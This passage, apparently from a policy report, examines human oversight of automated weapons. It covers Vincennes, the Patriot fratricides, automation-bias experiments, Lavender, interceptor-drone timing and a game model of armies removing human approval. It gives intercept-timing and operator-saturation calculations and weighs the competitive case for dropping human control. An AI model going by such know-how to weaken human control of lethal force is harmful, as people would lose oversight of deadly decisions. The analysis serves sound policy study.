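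Kahn and colleagues call the case algorithm aversion because, they say, Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the result. But by Crowe's account, nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. It is more accurate to say that the crew had correct altitude data and didn't use it.

The design of the displays made this easier. The large screens that Rogers relied on could not show altitude in real time, so someone had to read it off a small display and say it aloud. Crowe recommended that the large screens show vital data, possibly including whether a contact was climbing or descending, and that senior officers confirm important reports. The defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, said the Navy would modify the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Nobody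 was disciplined. Crist had issued a letter of censure to the air warfare adviser, but Carlucci ordered Crist to withdraw it.

### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), written by an Army psychologist who had known the system since the late 1970s, traces how the crews came to trust it completely.

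Patriot's software classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and the crews believed it. A British inquiry found that the crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute to decide. The public summary by the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, gives no such figure for the F/A-18.

A crew might have caught the mistake with outside help, but little was available. The electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Links to other radars were so weak that, in the Board's words, a battery "can be very much alone".

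The crews had also learned not to look for the system's mistakes. Hawley explained in an article for CNAS (2017) that Patriot has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode, and the Board described the procedures in Iraq as largely automatic. Operational tests had already shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training did not reflect this. Hawley quotes the prevailing attitude as "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." The Army's investigators criticised the training for relying on rote drills and concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

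This trust had some basis. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none of them caused any damage. Its procedures would have suited a heavy missile attack. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. With so many friendly flights per missile, even rare errors matter, as they did in the town with 20 soldiers. Two of the 11 engagements by American batteries were against their own side.

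The Board called for more operator control, with new displays and software, and for training on "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises". The Army developed new software to correct many of the faults, and Hawley's team wrote guidance on supervising automated systems and training people to do it. Hawley also warned against blaming the operators too much, as they had largely done what the Army trained them to do.

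The Vincennes crew relied too little on their instruments, and the Patriot crews relied too much on theirs. A general instruction to trust the machine, or to distrust it, would have prevented one disaster and encouraged the other.

### Experiments on taking a machine's advice

Experiments can show how often people supervise badly, which inquiries can't do because they study only cases that went wrong. However, none of the experiments gives participants control of a real weapon.

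In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from an aircraft's shape whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

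People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Among those advised by an AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those with some background, and 16% for those who knew most. Some knowledge of AI seems to make people overconfident in it.

The experiment measures how readily people change their minds, and changing your mind is not always a mistake. In the practice rounds, participants were right an average of 2.65 times out of five, while guessing would have averaged 2.5. Taking advice is quite reasonable for someone who can barely do the task. The survey also dates from 2022, before most people had much experience with chatbots.

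In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked people to simulate drone strikes. Participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to remember which symbol it had. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, and the robot told them it could be wrong.

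When a robot disagreed with them, participants reversed their identification in 58% of cases in a laboratory experiment with 135 people and in 67% of cases in an online experiment with 423 people. Decisions about whether to kill changed at similar rates. When the robot disagreed, accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the laboratory and from 65% to 41% online. Giving the robot a human appearance made little difference.

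These numbers are striking, but people had almost no information to base their judgments on. The symbol was no longer visible, nobody told them how often they or the robot had been right, and in the online experiment they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. The experiments show that people who are unsure will trust an untested machine a great deal. They are weaker evidence about someone who can plainly see contrary information, as the Vincennes adviser could. Holbrook and colleagues say that the task does not resemble military procedures and recommend testing people with relevant expertise.

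In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. For the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture, they estimated that cadets followed wrong advice 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the civilians, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

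This is the best evidence so far that military supervisors may do better than the public, but it doesn't establish why. Cadets scored 77% during practice and civilians 52%, and adjusting for those scores may not fully remove the effect of the cadets' greater skill at the task. The surveys were also three years apart. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training probably helped, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it.

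They also report that cadets showed algorithm aversion in 44% of trials, about the same as civilians, but this figure is probably misleading. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four-ninths of them, there should be about 524 trials with AI advice, and the paper counts 516. So the total appears to include trials where the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer and the cadet had nothing to change. Counting those as rejections of good advice greatly exaggerates aversion. The same problem would make the rates of automation bias somewhat too low, since a person who has already made the same mistake as the AI can't switch to it.

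Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while the description hardly affected civilians. The "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other, so the cadets were trusting a label, although paying attention to test results would be good practice in a real unit.

Identifying aircraft mostly tests a person as a fail-safe. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, tested a role closer to that of moral agent. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked in a simulated command centre with either a robot or a human adviser. They then had to choose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. Sacrificing all the civilians would result in 4 million deaths in total, and sacrificing all the soldiers would result in 6 million.

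After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer. When the adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths, 28 of those 30 changed again. The robot had about as much influence as the human. No group answered three times without advice, so some of the changes may have come from being asked again. None of the changes was clearly an error, because the dilemma has no agreed answer. But the result is a little worrying for anyone who wants the human in the loop to supply stable moral judgment. One recommendation could move many of these cadets in either direction, even though very few wrote that they were simply following it.

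A biased AI may continue to affect people's decisions after they stop using it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its characteristic mistakes after the researchers took it away.

### Lavender and the 20-second review

The best-known allegation that human review was a formality concerns the war in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing intelligence officers, reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark people as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man. The officers reportedly knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

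The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also think the reports of decisions within seconds were "likely incorrect", and cite a later Washington Post investigation. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence Israeli commanders chose to require in an identification.

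The 20-second figure therefore remains disputed, and it comes from people describing their own work. At that pace, one officer could approve 180 targets an hour. But what the officer checked may matter more than how long it took. Checking that the target is male would catch a woman whom the system had marked by mistake, but it would miss every wrongly marked man, even if the officer spent five minutes on it. Twenty seconds might be enough for a final approval if somebody else had already confirmed the target from separate sources. The army says this happened, but the officers' account suggests that often it did not.

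Kahn and colleagues' explanation is not reassuring either. If commanders decided in advance to accept that a certain share of targets would be misidentified, a reviewer who followed the rules would approve those targets too. People would still be making the decision, but they would be the commanders rather than the person reviewing each target.

Other armies face the same pressure to move quickly. An American corps using the Maven Smart System, which helps to find and identify targets, needed about 20 people to match a targeting cell that had required more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq, according to research that Kahn and colleagues cite. If the output is the same, each person is now responsible for about a hundred times as many targets, so each target gets far less human attention, even if the software does most of the work well. US forces have since reportedly used Maven in the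 war against Iran to bring information to commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

### Whether a nominal human is worse than none

An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that a reviewer who merely signs off gives an army "the worst of both options". Waiting for a person slows the weapon but adds little safety, because the person can't verify the machine's reasoning. Afterwards, the army can name that person as the one who decided. The piece compares this with a Microsoft arrangement in which American "digital escorts" entered code changes into Pentagon systems for engineers in China, often without understanding the changes.

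Davidovic (2022), in *What’s Wrong with Wanting a “Human in the Loop”?*, describes a subtler way to lose control. Developers test a weapon together with its operators. If the operators keep rejecting correct identifications, for example because something near the target looks like a school bus, the developers may change the display until the operators agree. Each change makes sense because the machine was right in the tests, but together the changes make it easy for operators to accept whatever the machine proposes. When the machine is wrong in unfamiliar conditions, the operator may no longer see the detail that would have revealed the mistake.

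These are good reasons to distrust a claim that a human is in the loop, but they don't quite show that having nobody there would be better. The Cipher Brief accepts that even a quick look can catch obvious errors that machines make and people don't. A nominal reviewer could cause more deaths than no reviewer only if the approval step changed how others behave. For instance, commanders might use a doubtful system more freely because they believe someone is checking it. That is plausible, but none of the experiments above tests it.

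The worry about responsibility has more support. An approval step can draw attention to the operator even when the important decisions were made earlier, as Hawley found with Patriot. But removing the operator would not automatically fix this. People made every important decision on the Vincennes, and nobody was disciplined.

### What could restore judgment

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) argue in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that organisations can reduce automation bias through training, design and procedures. The evidence that these remedies work is uneven.

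The West Point comparison is encouraging about training, and the Patriot investigations show what bad training does. Experience alone is less reliable. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a study in which inexperienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI's recommendation, and another in which experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission. The Vincennes adviser had served on the ship for five years and was fully qualified. The content of training probably matters more than its length. Practicing with a machine that is sometimes wrong, as the Defense Science Board wanted, at least gives people a reason to check it. No study described here measures whether crews trained that way catch more mistakes in combat.

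The strongest case is for giving supervisors independent evidence. Better links to other radars might have exposed Patriot's mistakes, and Petrov had a second source to check. Holbrook and colleagues found that participants were less likely to give way to the robot when their first answer was correct, which suggests that even a weak memory of the truth offers some protection. But the evidence has to come from a source other than the machine's recommendation, and it has to be quick to read, since the Vincennes crew had the correct altitude in front of them and still missed it.

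Making people commit to an answer before they see the machine's is a popular suggestion and may help, but participants in all of these advice experiments did that, and many still changed their minds. Holbrook and colleagues also propose a compulsory pause for thought, or showing the machine's advice only on request. They cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overreliance on an AI, but the task was planning healthy meals.

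Workload limits make obvious sense but have the least direct evidence. Horowitz and Kahn found that people changed their answers about 3 percentage points more often in harder rounds. Those rounds increased time pressure and hid parts of the aircraft, so the effect of time alone is unclear. Captain Rogers was fighting gunboats while he judged the airliner, and would surely have done better with one problem at a time. None of this shows how many targets a person can properly review in an hour, and that number must depend on the target and the evidence.

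An army could test its own reviewers by mixing known false targets into exercises without warning, then counting how many the reviewers catch and how many real targets they wrongly reject. These are the *c* and *o* of the earlier formula. If reviewers catch almost none of the false targets at the pace an operation requires, The Cipher Brief is right that the army should either slow the system down or narrow its task until they can, or admit that the weapon is effectively autonomous and control it as such.

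## When there is no time for a person to decide

An army can give its supervisors more time by hiring more of them or by slowing an operation down. It cannot ask an incoming missile to wait. The time for a decision then depends on how far away a sensor can detect the threat and how late a defensive weapon can still stop it:

time to decide = (detection range − latest launch range) / speed of the threat

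The latest launch range is the threat's distance at the last moment when firing an interceptor would still work.

### A missile over the horizon

A missile that skims the waves leaves a ship little time to respond. Radar beams travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides a low missile from the ship's radar until it is quite close. A common approximation for the greatest distance at which the radar can detect the missile is 4.12 × (√a + √m) kilometres, where *a* and *m* are the heights of the antenna and the missile in metres. With the antenna at 20 metres and the missile at 5, this gives 27.6 kilometres. If the ship must launch its interceptor before the missile comes within 10 kilometres, it has to do so while the missile covers 17.6 kilometres. That takes about 59 seconds at 300 metres a second, slightly below the speed of sound, and about 20 seconds at 900 metres a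 second.

An operator who needs ten seconds to approve each target would have time to approve five of the slower missiles or one of the faster ones. A real crew would have less time, because the radar has to confirm a detection and somebody has to notice it.

Using the same 10 kilometres for both missiles also overstates the time available to decide against the faster one, which travels farther while the interceptor flies out. To hit a missile of speed *v* at a distance *D* from the ship, an interceptor of average speed *u* must launch when the missile is *D*(1 + *v*/*u*) away. If the interceptor averages 900 metres a second, launching when the slower missile is 10 kilometres away destroys it 7.5 kilometres from the ship. To destroy the faster missile at the same distance, the ship must launch when it is 15 kilometres away, which leaves 14 seconds for the decision instead of 20.

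A navy can get more warning by putting radar higher up. A sufficiently powerful radar on an aircraft at 3,000 metres could in principle detect the same missile from about 235 kilometres away, which would give the crew about four minutes even against the faster missile. So a shortage of time can be a reason to buy better sensors as well as to automate, though a ship can't count on having such an aircraft overhead.

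The ten seconds allowed for each approval is an assumption. ARI proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with waivers for commanders and exclusions for time-critical defences. At five seconds each, the operator could approve 11 of the slower missiles or three of the faster ones. Five seconds might be enough to confirm that an object is falling on a base like a mortar round, but far too little to establish that a distant aircraft is an airliner. The captain of the Vincennes knew of a possible threat for nearly four minutes before deciding to fire, and he still mistook an airliner for an attacking aircraft.

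The 90 seconds that Emil Michael gives for responding to a hypersonic missile would be enough for several ten-second approvals. But extra time would help an operator who can't tell what to shoot at only if more information arrived in that time.

### When many threats arrive together

Slow threats, in large enough numbers, can also leave a person no time to decide. Defence Blog's *Ukraine crosses new line* calls the problem of mass drone attacks "arithmetic", because one operator can deal with only so many targets a minute.

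Janes, a defence publisher, describes a Ukrainian interceptor drone that flies at about 300 kilometres an hour and has a radar with an effective range of 15 kilometres. Suppose such interceptors defend a town against propeller-driven attack drones flying at 180 kilometres an hour, and the defenders want to hit them at least 5 kilometres away so that the wreckage falls outside the town. By the same formula as for the ship, each interceptor must take off before its target is 8 kilometres away. An attack drone takes 140 seconds to fly from 15 kilometres to 8. One operator could approve attacks on 14 targets in that time, so the town would need eight operators if 100 drones arrived together.

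Spreading the attack out does not necessarily help. If a new drone comes within range every five seconds and each approval takes ten, the operator falls one drone further behind every ten seconds and is too late for the 28th drone. Slower drones would only delay that moment.

Faster drones make the problem much worse. If the attacking drones fly at 540 kilometres an hour, the interceptors have to take off when their targets are 14 kilometres away. That leaves less than seven seconds, so tripling the speed cuts the time by a factor of 21. Russia has fitted jet engines to its Geran attack drones to outrun Ukraine's interceptors, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has shown its answer to Russia's most powerful drones*. On 21 August 2026, jet-powered Gerans struck a shopping centre in Kryvyi Rih, killing at least 15 people and injuring 130.

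Ukraine responded with a jet-powered interceptor of its own, the Alexa Spatium. In the example, doubling the interceptor's speed to 600 kilometres an hour would raise the time for a decision from 7 seconds to 37. Faster interceptors can therefore give a person more time to decide, as can placing the radar further forward.

An operator can also approve attacking a group of targets at once. If 20 drones cross the front line in formation and head for a city, one decision may be enough for all of them. This keeps a person in the loop, but a friendly aircraft that strays into the formation will get less individual attention.

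### Defensive weapons, from tanks to warships

Armed forces already use several defences that can fire automatically. The times in this table are rough because they depend on the range and the type of threat.

| Defence | Time available | What the person does | Automatic fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank protection, such as Israel's Trophy | Under a second against a rocket from nearby | Switches the system on or off | Yes, in normal use |
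| Close-in naval guns, such as Phalanx | A few seconds | Chooses the mode, watches, and can stop the gun | Yes |
| C-RAM, against rockets and mortar rounds | Up to about half a minute | Approves each engagement | Possible, but US doctrine requires approval |
| Iron Dome, against rockets | About 15 to 90 seconds | Watches the software's proposals and can approve or stop a launch | Reportedly possible |
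| Aegis, against missiles and aircraft | Seconds to several minutes | Sets the rules and the mode, then approves or supervises | Yes |

Tank protection is the clearest case. A rocket-propelled grenade fired from 150 metres away at 300 metres a second arrives in half a second. Nobody could notice it, judge it and approve a response in that time. Instead, a radar on the tank detects the grenade, a computer works out whether it will hit, and a launcher fires a burst of small projectiles at it. The crew decides beforehand whether to have the system on, which depends largely on who is standing near the tank.

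Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, is a ship's last defence against missiles. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last 2 kilometres in less than seven seconds. A US Navy training text, *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, also describes the Ship Self-Defense System, which connects a ship's sensors and weapons. It combines detections from several radars with identification signals and intercepted enemy transmissions, then ranks the threats. It can show the operators a recommendation to engage. In automatic mode, it can fire the weapons, jam the missile, launch decoys, or do several of these at once. In principle, a crew short of time could automate the jamming and decoys first, since a mistake with those is less likely to kill someone.

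Automatic guns can also hit friendly ships nearby. During the 1991 Gulf War, the American battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that confuses radar, to protect itself from an Iraqi missile. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, was in an automatic mode and fired at the chaff. Four rounds hit the Missouri but killed nobody.

C-RAM uses a land version of the Phalanx gun. Sparrow and Henschke note that the system could engage targets without supervision, but doctrine requires an operator's approval to reduce the risk of hitting friendly forces. A mortar round may stay in the air for about half a minute, long enough for the operator's brief checks. A mistaken burst could also do more harm at a base with helicopters coming and going than around a ship alone at sea. The same gun can therefore have a human in the loop on land and on the loop at sea, and a high-speed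 threat does not by itself rule out human approval.

Iron Dome, Israel's defence against short-range rockets, deals with larger salvos. Residents of Sderot, beside Gaza, have about 15 seconds of warning, and those of Tel Aviv about 90. The software predicts where each rocket will land and proposes ignoring those heading for open ground, which saves interceptors and gives the operator fewer decisions to make. When a mistake harms someone, it is usually an Israeli civilian whom the system failed to protect, because a needless launch usually does no more than waste an interceptor.

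The US Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes Aegis as automated "from detection to kill", with a radar that can track more than 100 targets. No crew can examine that many targets one by one in a few seconds, so the crew can enter rules in advance about which speeds, altitudes and courses count as a threat, and decide how far the computer may act on those rules without further approval.

Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, writes in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) that the automatic modes of Aegis and Patriot are meant for large raids that would overwhelm the operators. He adds that both systems can return quickly to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are in the area. Misused automation can also leave an army without the defence system. After the second Patriot shootdown in 2003,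 the US military effectively took the system offline (CNAS, 2026).

Automatic firing modes make sense against particular threats, and a crew should not choose one simply because the system offers it. The Vincennes tracked Iran Air Flight 655 for seven minutes before shooting it down. A crew that needs automatic fire against missiles flying just above the waves could still require a person's approval to fire on anything flying high along a civilian air route.

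### Interceptor drones in 2026

Ukraine now uses interceptor drones on a large scale. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) reports that the country produced 100,000 of them in the past year and that more than 60% of their missions succeeded. By February 2026 these drones accounted for 30% of the country's air defence kills, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Interceptor Drones Now Account for 30% of Air Defense Kills* (2026).

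At a 60% success rate, two interceptors stop a target 84% of the time and three stop it 94% of the time, if each attempt succeeds or fails independently. A crew that waits to see whether the first interceptor misses needs enough time for a second flight. Without that time, it must launch several at once, which requires more interceptors but not necessarily more approvals.

The newest interceptors automate most of the work after a person approves the attack. *Next-generation interceptors*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes a system that automates 95% of the process, from launching the interceptor to destroying a Shahed-type attack drone. The operator follows the targets, selects one and orders the attack. The interceptor then flies to the target, identifies it, tracks it and hits it without further help. Ukraine has tested the system in combat in the Kharkiv region. Less than a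 year earlier, the developer had only a prototype.

A person still chooses the target, which is outside the 95% that is automated, so the interceptor is semi-autonomous by this report's definitions. It saves time because nobody has to fly it. In the example of the town, a pilot who had to steer each interceptor by hand for a minute could launch only two or three in the 140 seconds available, while an operator who only approves targets could launch 14. Automating the flight therefore brings most of the benefit and leaves the decision to a person.

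Another Ukrainian manufacturer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that will require people only at the last step, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). If that step is a separate approval for each drone, one operator taking ten seconds per approval would need almost 11 minutes to approve all 64. Using all the drones against one raid would then require several operators or a way to approve targets in groups.

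An operator who is asked last may get a much better picture from the interceptor's camera, but has only seconds to look at it. The Ministry of Defence's system requests approval earlier, when the operator has more time but a poorer picture. For attack drones, the earlier approval is probably good enough in most cases, because they carry no crew and few civilian aircraft fly over Ukraine during the war. The main risks are hitting a friendly aircraft and dropping wreckage on people below.

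### Fast flying

All these systems respond to incoming threats. Supporters of autonomous weapons also apply the speed argument to attack, and air combat is their most vivid example.

In August 2020 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, a competition in simulated close combat between F-16 fighters. Eight teams had spent less than a year training AI agents. The winning agent, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force pilot 5–0, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). The second-placed agent had also beaten a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) explains that this agent switched between several learned ways of flying, each specialised for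 a different part of the fight.

The simulation was a favourable setting for a machine. Each fight involved one aircraft against another within visual range, and nobody had to identify the enemy. The program's manager, Colonel Dan Javorsek, called it a "limited environment". Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that the agents had also not yet learned to follow training rules or to avoid manoeuvres that would break the aircraft.

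DARPA and the Air Force next put AI agents in control of the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16. It made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, during which the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, according to the US Air Force. In September 2023 it fought mock battles against an F-16 with a human pilot. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet (610 metres) of each other at speeds of up to 1,200 miles an hour, fast enough to cover that distance in little more than a second. Two safety pilots sat in the X-62A and never had to take over. Officials would not say how often the AI won, because the purpose was to show that such tests could be safe.

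These results are good evidence that a machine can fly a dogfight and that waiting for a person to approve each turn would be too slow to work, but not that a machine should choose whom to fight. A pilot or commander can identify an aircraft as hostile before the dogfight begins, and its identity doesn't change during the fight. The software could then manoeuvre and fire at that aircraft without further approval, much as a homing missile steers towards its target after launch.

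This separation would be harder to maintain in a fight between many aircraft, where friends and enemies cross paths and somebody may have to pick a new target within seconds. DARPA, which is working towards such fights, announced in July 2026 that an AI agent had flown a standard F-16 fitted with a modification kit called VENOM, and that it planned tests with several aircraft. A pilot in the cockpit can switch between human and AI control. DARPA (2026) calls this "human-on-the-loop", but in these tests the person supervises the flying, not a series of lethal attacks. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who managed the program, said that "many hard questions remain" about whether combat AI would perform well and deserve trust in the confusion of war.

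### Fast planning

Before an attack, a headquarters has to decide which aircraft, weapons and supporting forces to use. The US Air Force has tested how much AI can speed this up in a series of experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* describes the first, held in Las Vegas in April 2025.

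In the second experiment, that summer, seven teams built software to choose a weapon for a target that somebody had already identified. The US Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software made recommendations in less than ten seconds, produced 30 times as many options as teams of people working without it, and was about as accurate as they were. Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At ten seconds per solution, a person would need nearly 17 hours to check 6,000 of them, so a commander would have to rely on the software to narrow them down.

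Major General Robert Claude of the US Space Force, who took part, gave a more cautious account in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He said the software produced ten options in roughly eight seconds, while the operators produced three in 16 minutes. That is a much smaller advantage in quantity than the official figure. Some of the software's options also would not have worked. For example, it might propose a weapon with an infrared sensor when the sky was too cloudy to use one. Claude expected that there would still have to be "a human to decide this is the right thing to do".

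The third experiment, in September 2025, involved more complicated plans that combined routes, fuel, timing and supporting forces. Operators from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom took part. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that the software needed less than a minute, while people typically needed about 19 minutes. The best software produced viable and tactically valid plans 97% of the time, compared with 48% for people.

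The result is impressive, but it compares the best software with typical human performance. The simulation also did not fully include weather, which had caused the mistake Claude described. Organisers added its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed, so the 97% doesn't show that the developers had solved that problem. One operator, who was sceptical at first, called some of the software's plans "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on.

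Faster planning can leave more time for human judgment. If software cuts planning from 19 minutes to one, a commander could spend two minutes reviewing the plan and still finish more than six times as fast as before. The Air Force describes the experiments similarly. In the latest one, software handled much of the data processing so that people could make the decisions, according to Henley in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*.

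DASH also tested whether plans were viable, meaning that they would work, but what matters most in approving a target is whether it is the right one. A viable plan could still be a plan to attack the wrong building, and the software would have done its job if it had matched the perfect weapon to that building.

### Which attacks cannot wait

The Cipher Brief objects that a faster staff will not be enough if the enemy removes people from the decision. Once software has cut the time for the other steps to almost nothing, the person's decision takes most of the time that remains. An opponent who lets the machine decide could then act many times faster, and the side that waits for a person's approval might lose before it can control anything.

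This argument is persuasive for computer networks. The Cipher Brief cites an industry tracker that measures the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack that uses it. That interval fell to about a year around 2021, a month in 2025, and less than a day in 2026. A defender who takes a day to approve a repair may be too late. But bombs and drones take much longer than code to reach their targets. If a drone takes 20 minutes to reach a formation of tanks, a ten-second approval adds less than 1% to the time. The operator could also decide during the flight if the communications link works. The Cipher Brief treats lethal attacks as the harder case and rejects a general rule in either direction.

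A ten-second delay matters more if the target is about to disappear or fire, like a mobile missile launcher, which shoots and then drives away. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States developed a small weapon called LOCAAS to hunt these launchers. According to Work, it could fly out 70 miles, search 62 square miles and attack whatever matched its library of targets. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders feared that it would attack the wrong things, especially over a larger area or a longer search. A data link would have let the weapon consult an operator, but would have added cost and a new vulnerability. The main difficulty with these launchers was finding them in time, and a weapon already overhead helps with that whether or not a person then has ten seconds to look at its picture.

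Work also gives an example in which individual approval really is impractical. The CBU-105, a bomb that American forces used in Iraq in 2003, releases 40 small warheads, each of which can find and attack an armoured vehicle. They strike within seconds, so approving every hit would take 40 operators, and he is right that this would be absurd. But a person chooses the group of vehicles before the bomb falls, and usually has much more than a few seconds to do so. Under ideal conditions the warheads cover an area of only 1,500 by 500 feet. The example supports letting weapons finish an attack that a person has approved, but has little bearing on whether they should begin one.

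An attack is less urgent when its targets are not attacking anyone at that moment. Small Wars Journal relays a New Scientist report of a test near Bakhmut about two years earlier, involving Kokhanovskyy's company. Ten quadcopters flew towards the front line with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two Russian soldiers died. The account gives no reason to think the soldiers would have escaped if someone had taken ten seconds to check who they were. Ukraine currently forbids fully autonomous targeting at the final stage, though Kokhanovskyy believes the rules should change.

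An ambush is a harder case. Soldiers under fire may have a second or two to shoot back, and a gun that returned fire automatically might save them. But the gun would have to distinguish the attackers from anyone sheltering nearby, in a confused scene and with no time to check. Detectors are weak at this, and the soldiers can often do it better. A machine that showed them where the shots came from would save them some time and still let them decide.

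The US Army War College's 2026 monograph on autonomous weapons considers three missions: protecting forces, attacking critical targets and denying terrain to an enemy. The argument from speed is much stronger for protecting forces than for the other two. A critical target may be fleeting, but planners often know about it for days, and a weapon that guards a stretch of ground is useful mainly because it can stay there.

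Automatic fire needs limits even when it is used for defence. It is easiest to justify against incoming objects with no one aboard, over a small area that the defenders can keep clear, with a supervisor close enough to notice a friendly helicopter and switch the weapon off. The supervisor may be too late to stop the first wrong shot but could prevent the next. Extending the weapon's range brings in more aircraft and people that the supervisor can't see, and usually gives more time to identify them. A commander who wants automatic fire at long range should therefore have to show why there is still no time for a person to decide.

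## What happens when both sides remove the human

Taking ten seconds to approve an attack may be a small disadvantage against an army that also waits for human approval, but a large one against an army that doesn't. So even a government that would prefer to keep the human in the loop has reason to worry about whether its rivals will do the same.

### The competitive argument

Senior Pentagon officials discussed this worry in public in 2016 and 2017, and Scharre collected some of their remarks on his slides. In May 2016 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" and the machines turned out to make decisions faster, "even if they're bad". That August Frank Kendall, who was in charge of buying weapons, said "others are going to do it" and the United States would be at "a fundamental disadvantage if we don't".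 In July 2017 General Paul Selva, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted "a raucous debate" about whether to take humans out of lethal decisions, and called himself "an advocate of keeping that restriction".

Work believed that people and machines working together would beat robots without oversight, but Kendall worried that this was too optimistic, according to a Breaking Defense story, *Should US Unleash War Robots?* (2016). Army leaders replied to Kendall that robots might shoot civilians. The Daily Herald reported Work's rule that the United States would delegate authority to machines only for "things that go faster than human reaction time", such as cyber or electronic warfare. He expected authoritarian governments to go further, because autonomous weapons would let a few leaders act without relying on their troops' judgment.

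The officials were making predictions, and none pointed to an enemy that had gained an advantage by removing the human. But the argument influences policy. ARI describes a push across two US administrations to treat military AI as a race in which moving slowly is worse than moving before the safety problems are solved. The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* calls fully autonomous weapons necessary for defending the island, though its main reason is jamming.

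### A game between two armies

Suppose two armies each decide whether to keep a person in the loop. If both keep the person, each scores zero. If only one removes the person, it gains *s* from being faster and the other loses *s*. An army that removes the person also loses *c* from its own weapons' extra mistakes, such as friendly fire. Its enemy loses *k* from those mistakes, for example when they kill the enemy's civilians or widen the war.

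The table gives our side's score when *s* is 3 and *k* is 1. The numbers are invented.

| Our choice | Enemy's choice | Score if mistakes are cheap (*c* = 1) | Score if mistakes are costly (*c* = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | Keep | 0 | 0 |
| Remove | Keep | 2 | −1 |
| Keep | Remove | −4 | −4 |
| Remove | Remove | −2 | −5 |

If mistakes do little harm, each army does better by removing the person, whatever the enemy does. It gets 2 instead of 0 if the enemy keeps the person, and −2 instead of −4 if the enemy doesn't. Both armies therefore end up with −2, when they could have had 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If mistakes do serious harm, each army does better by keeping the person, whatever the enemy does. It gets 0 instead of −1 if the enemy also keeps the person. If the enemy removes the person, the army is still worse off, but it gets −4 instead of the −5 it would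 get by doing the same.

In general, a side benefits from removing the person if *s* is greater than *c*. Kendall's remark depends on that being the case. Work's faith in human-machine teams implies that it isn't, either because unsupervised machines make serious mistakes or because a person can approve targets without slowing the machines much.

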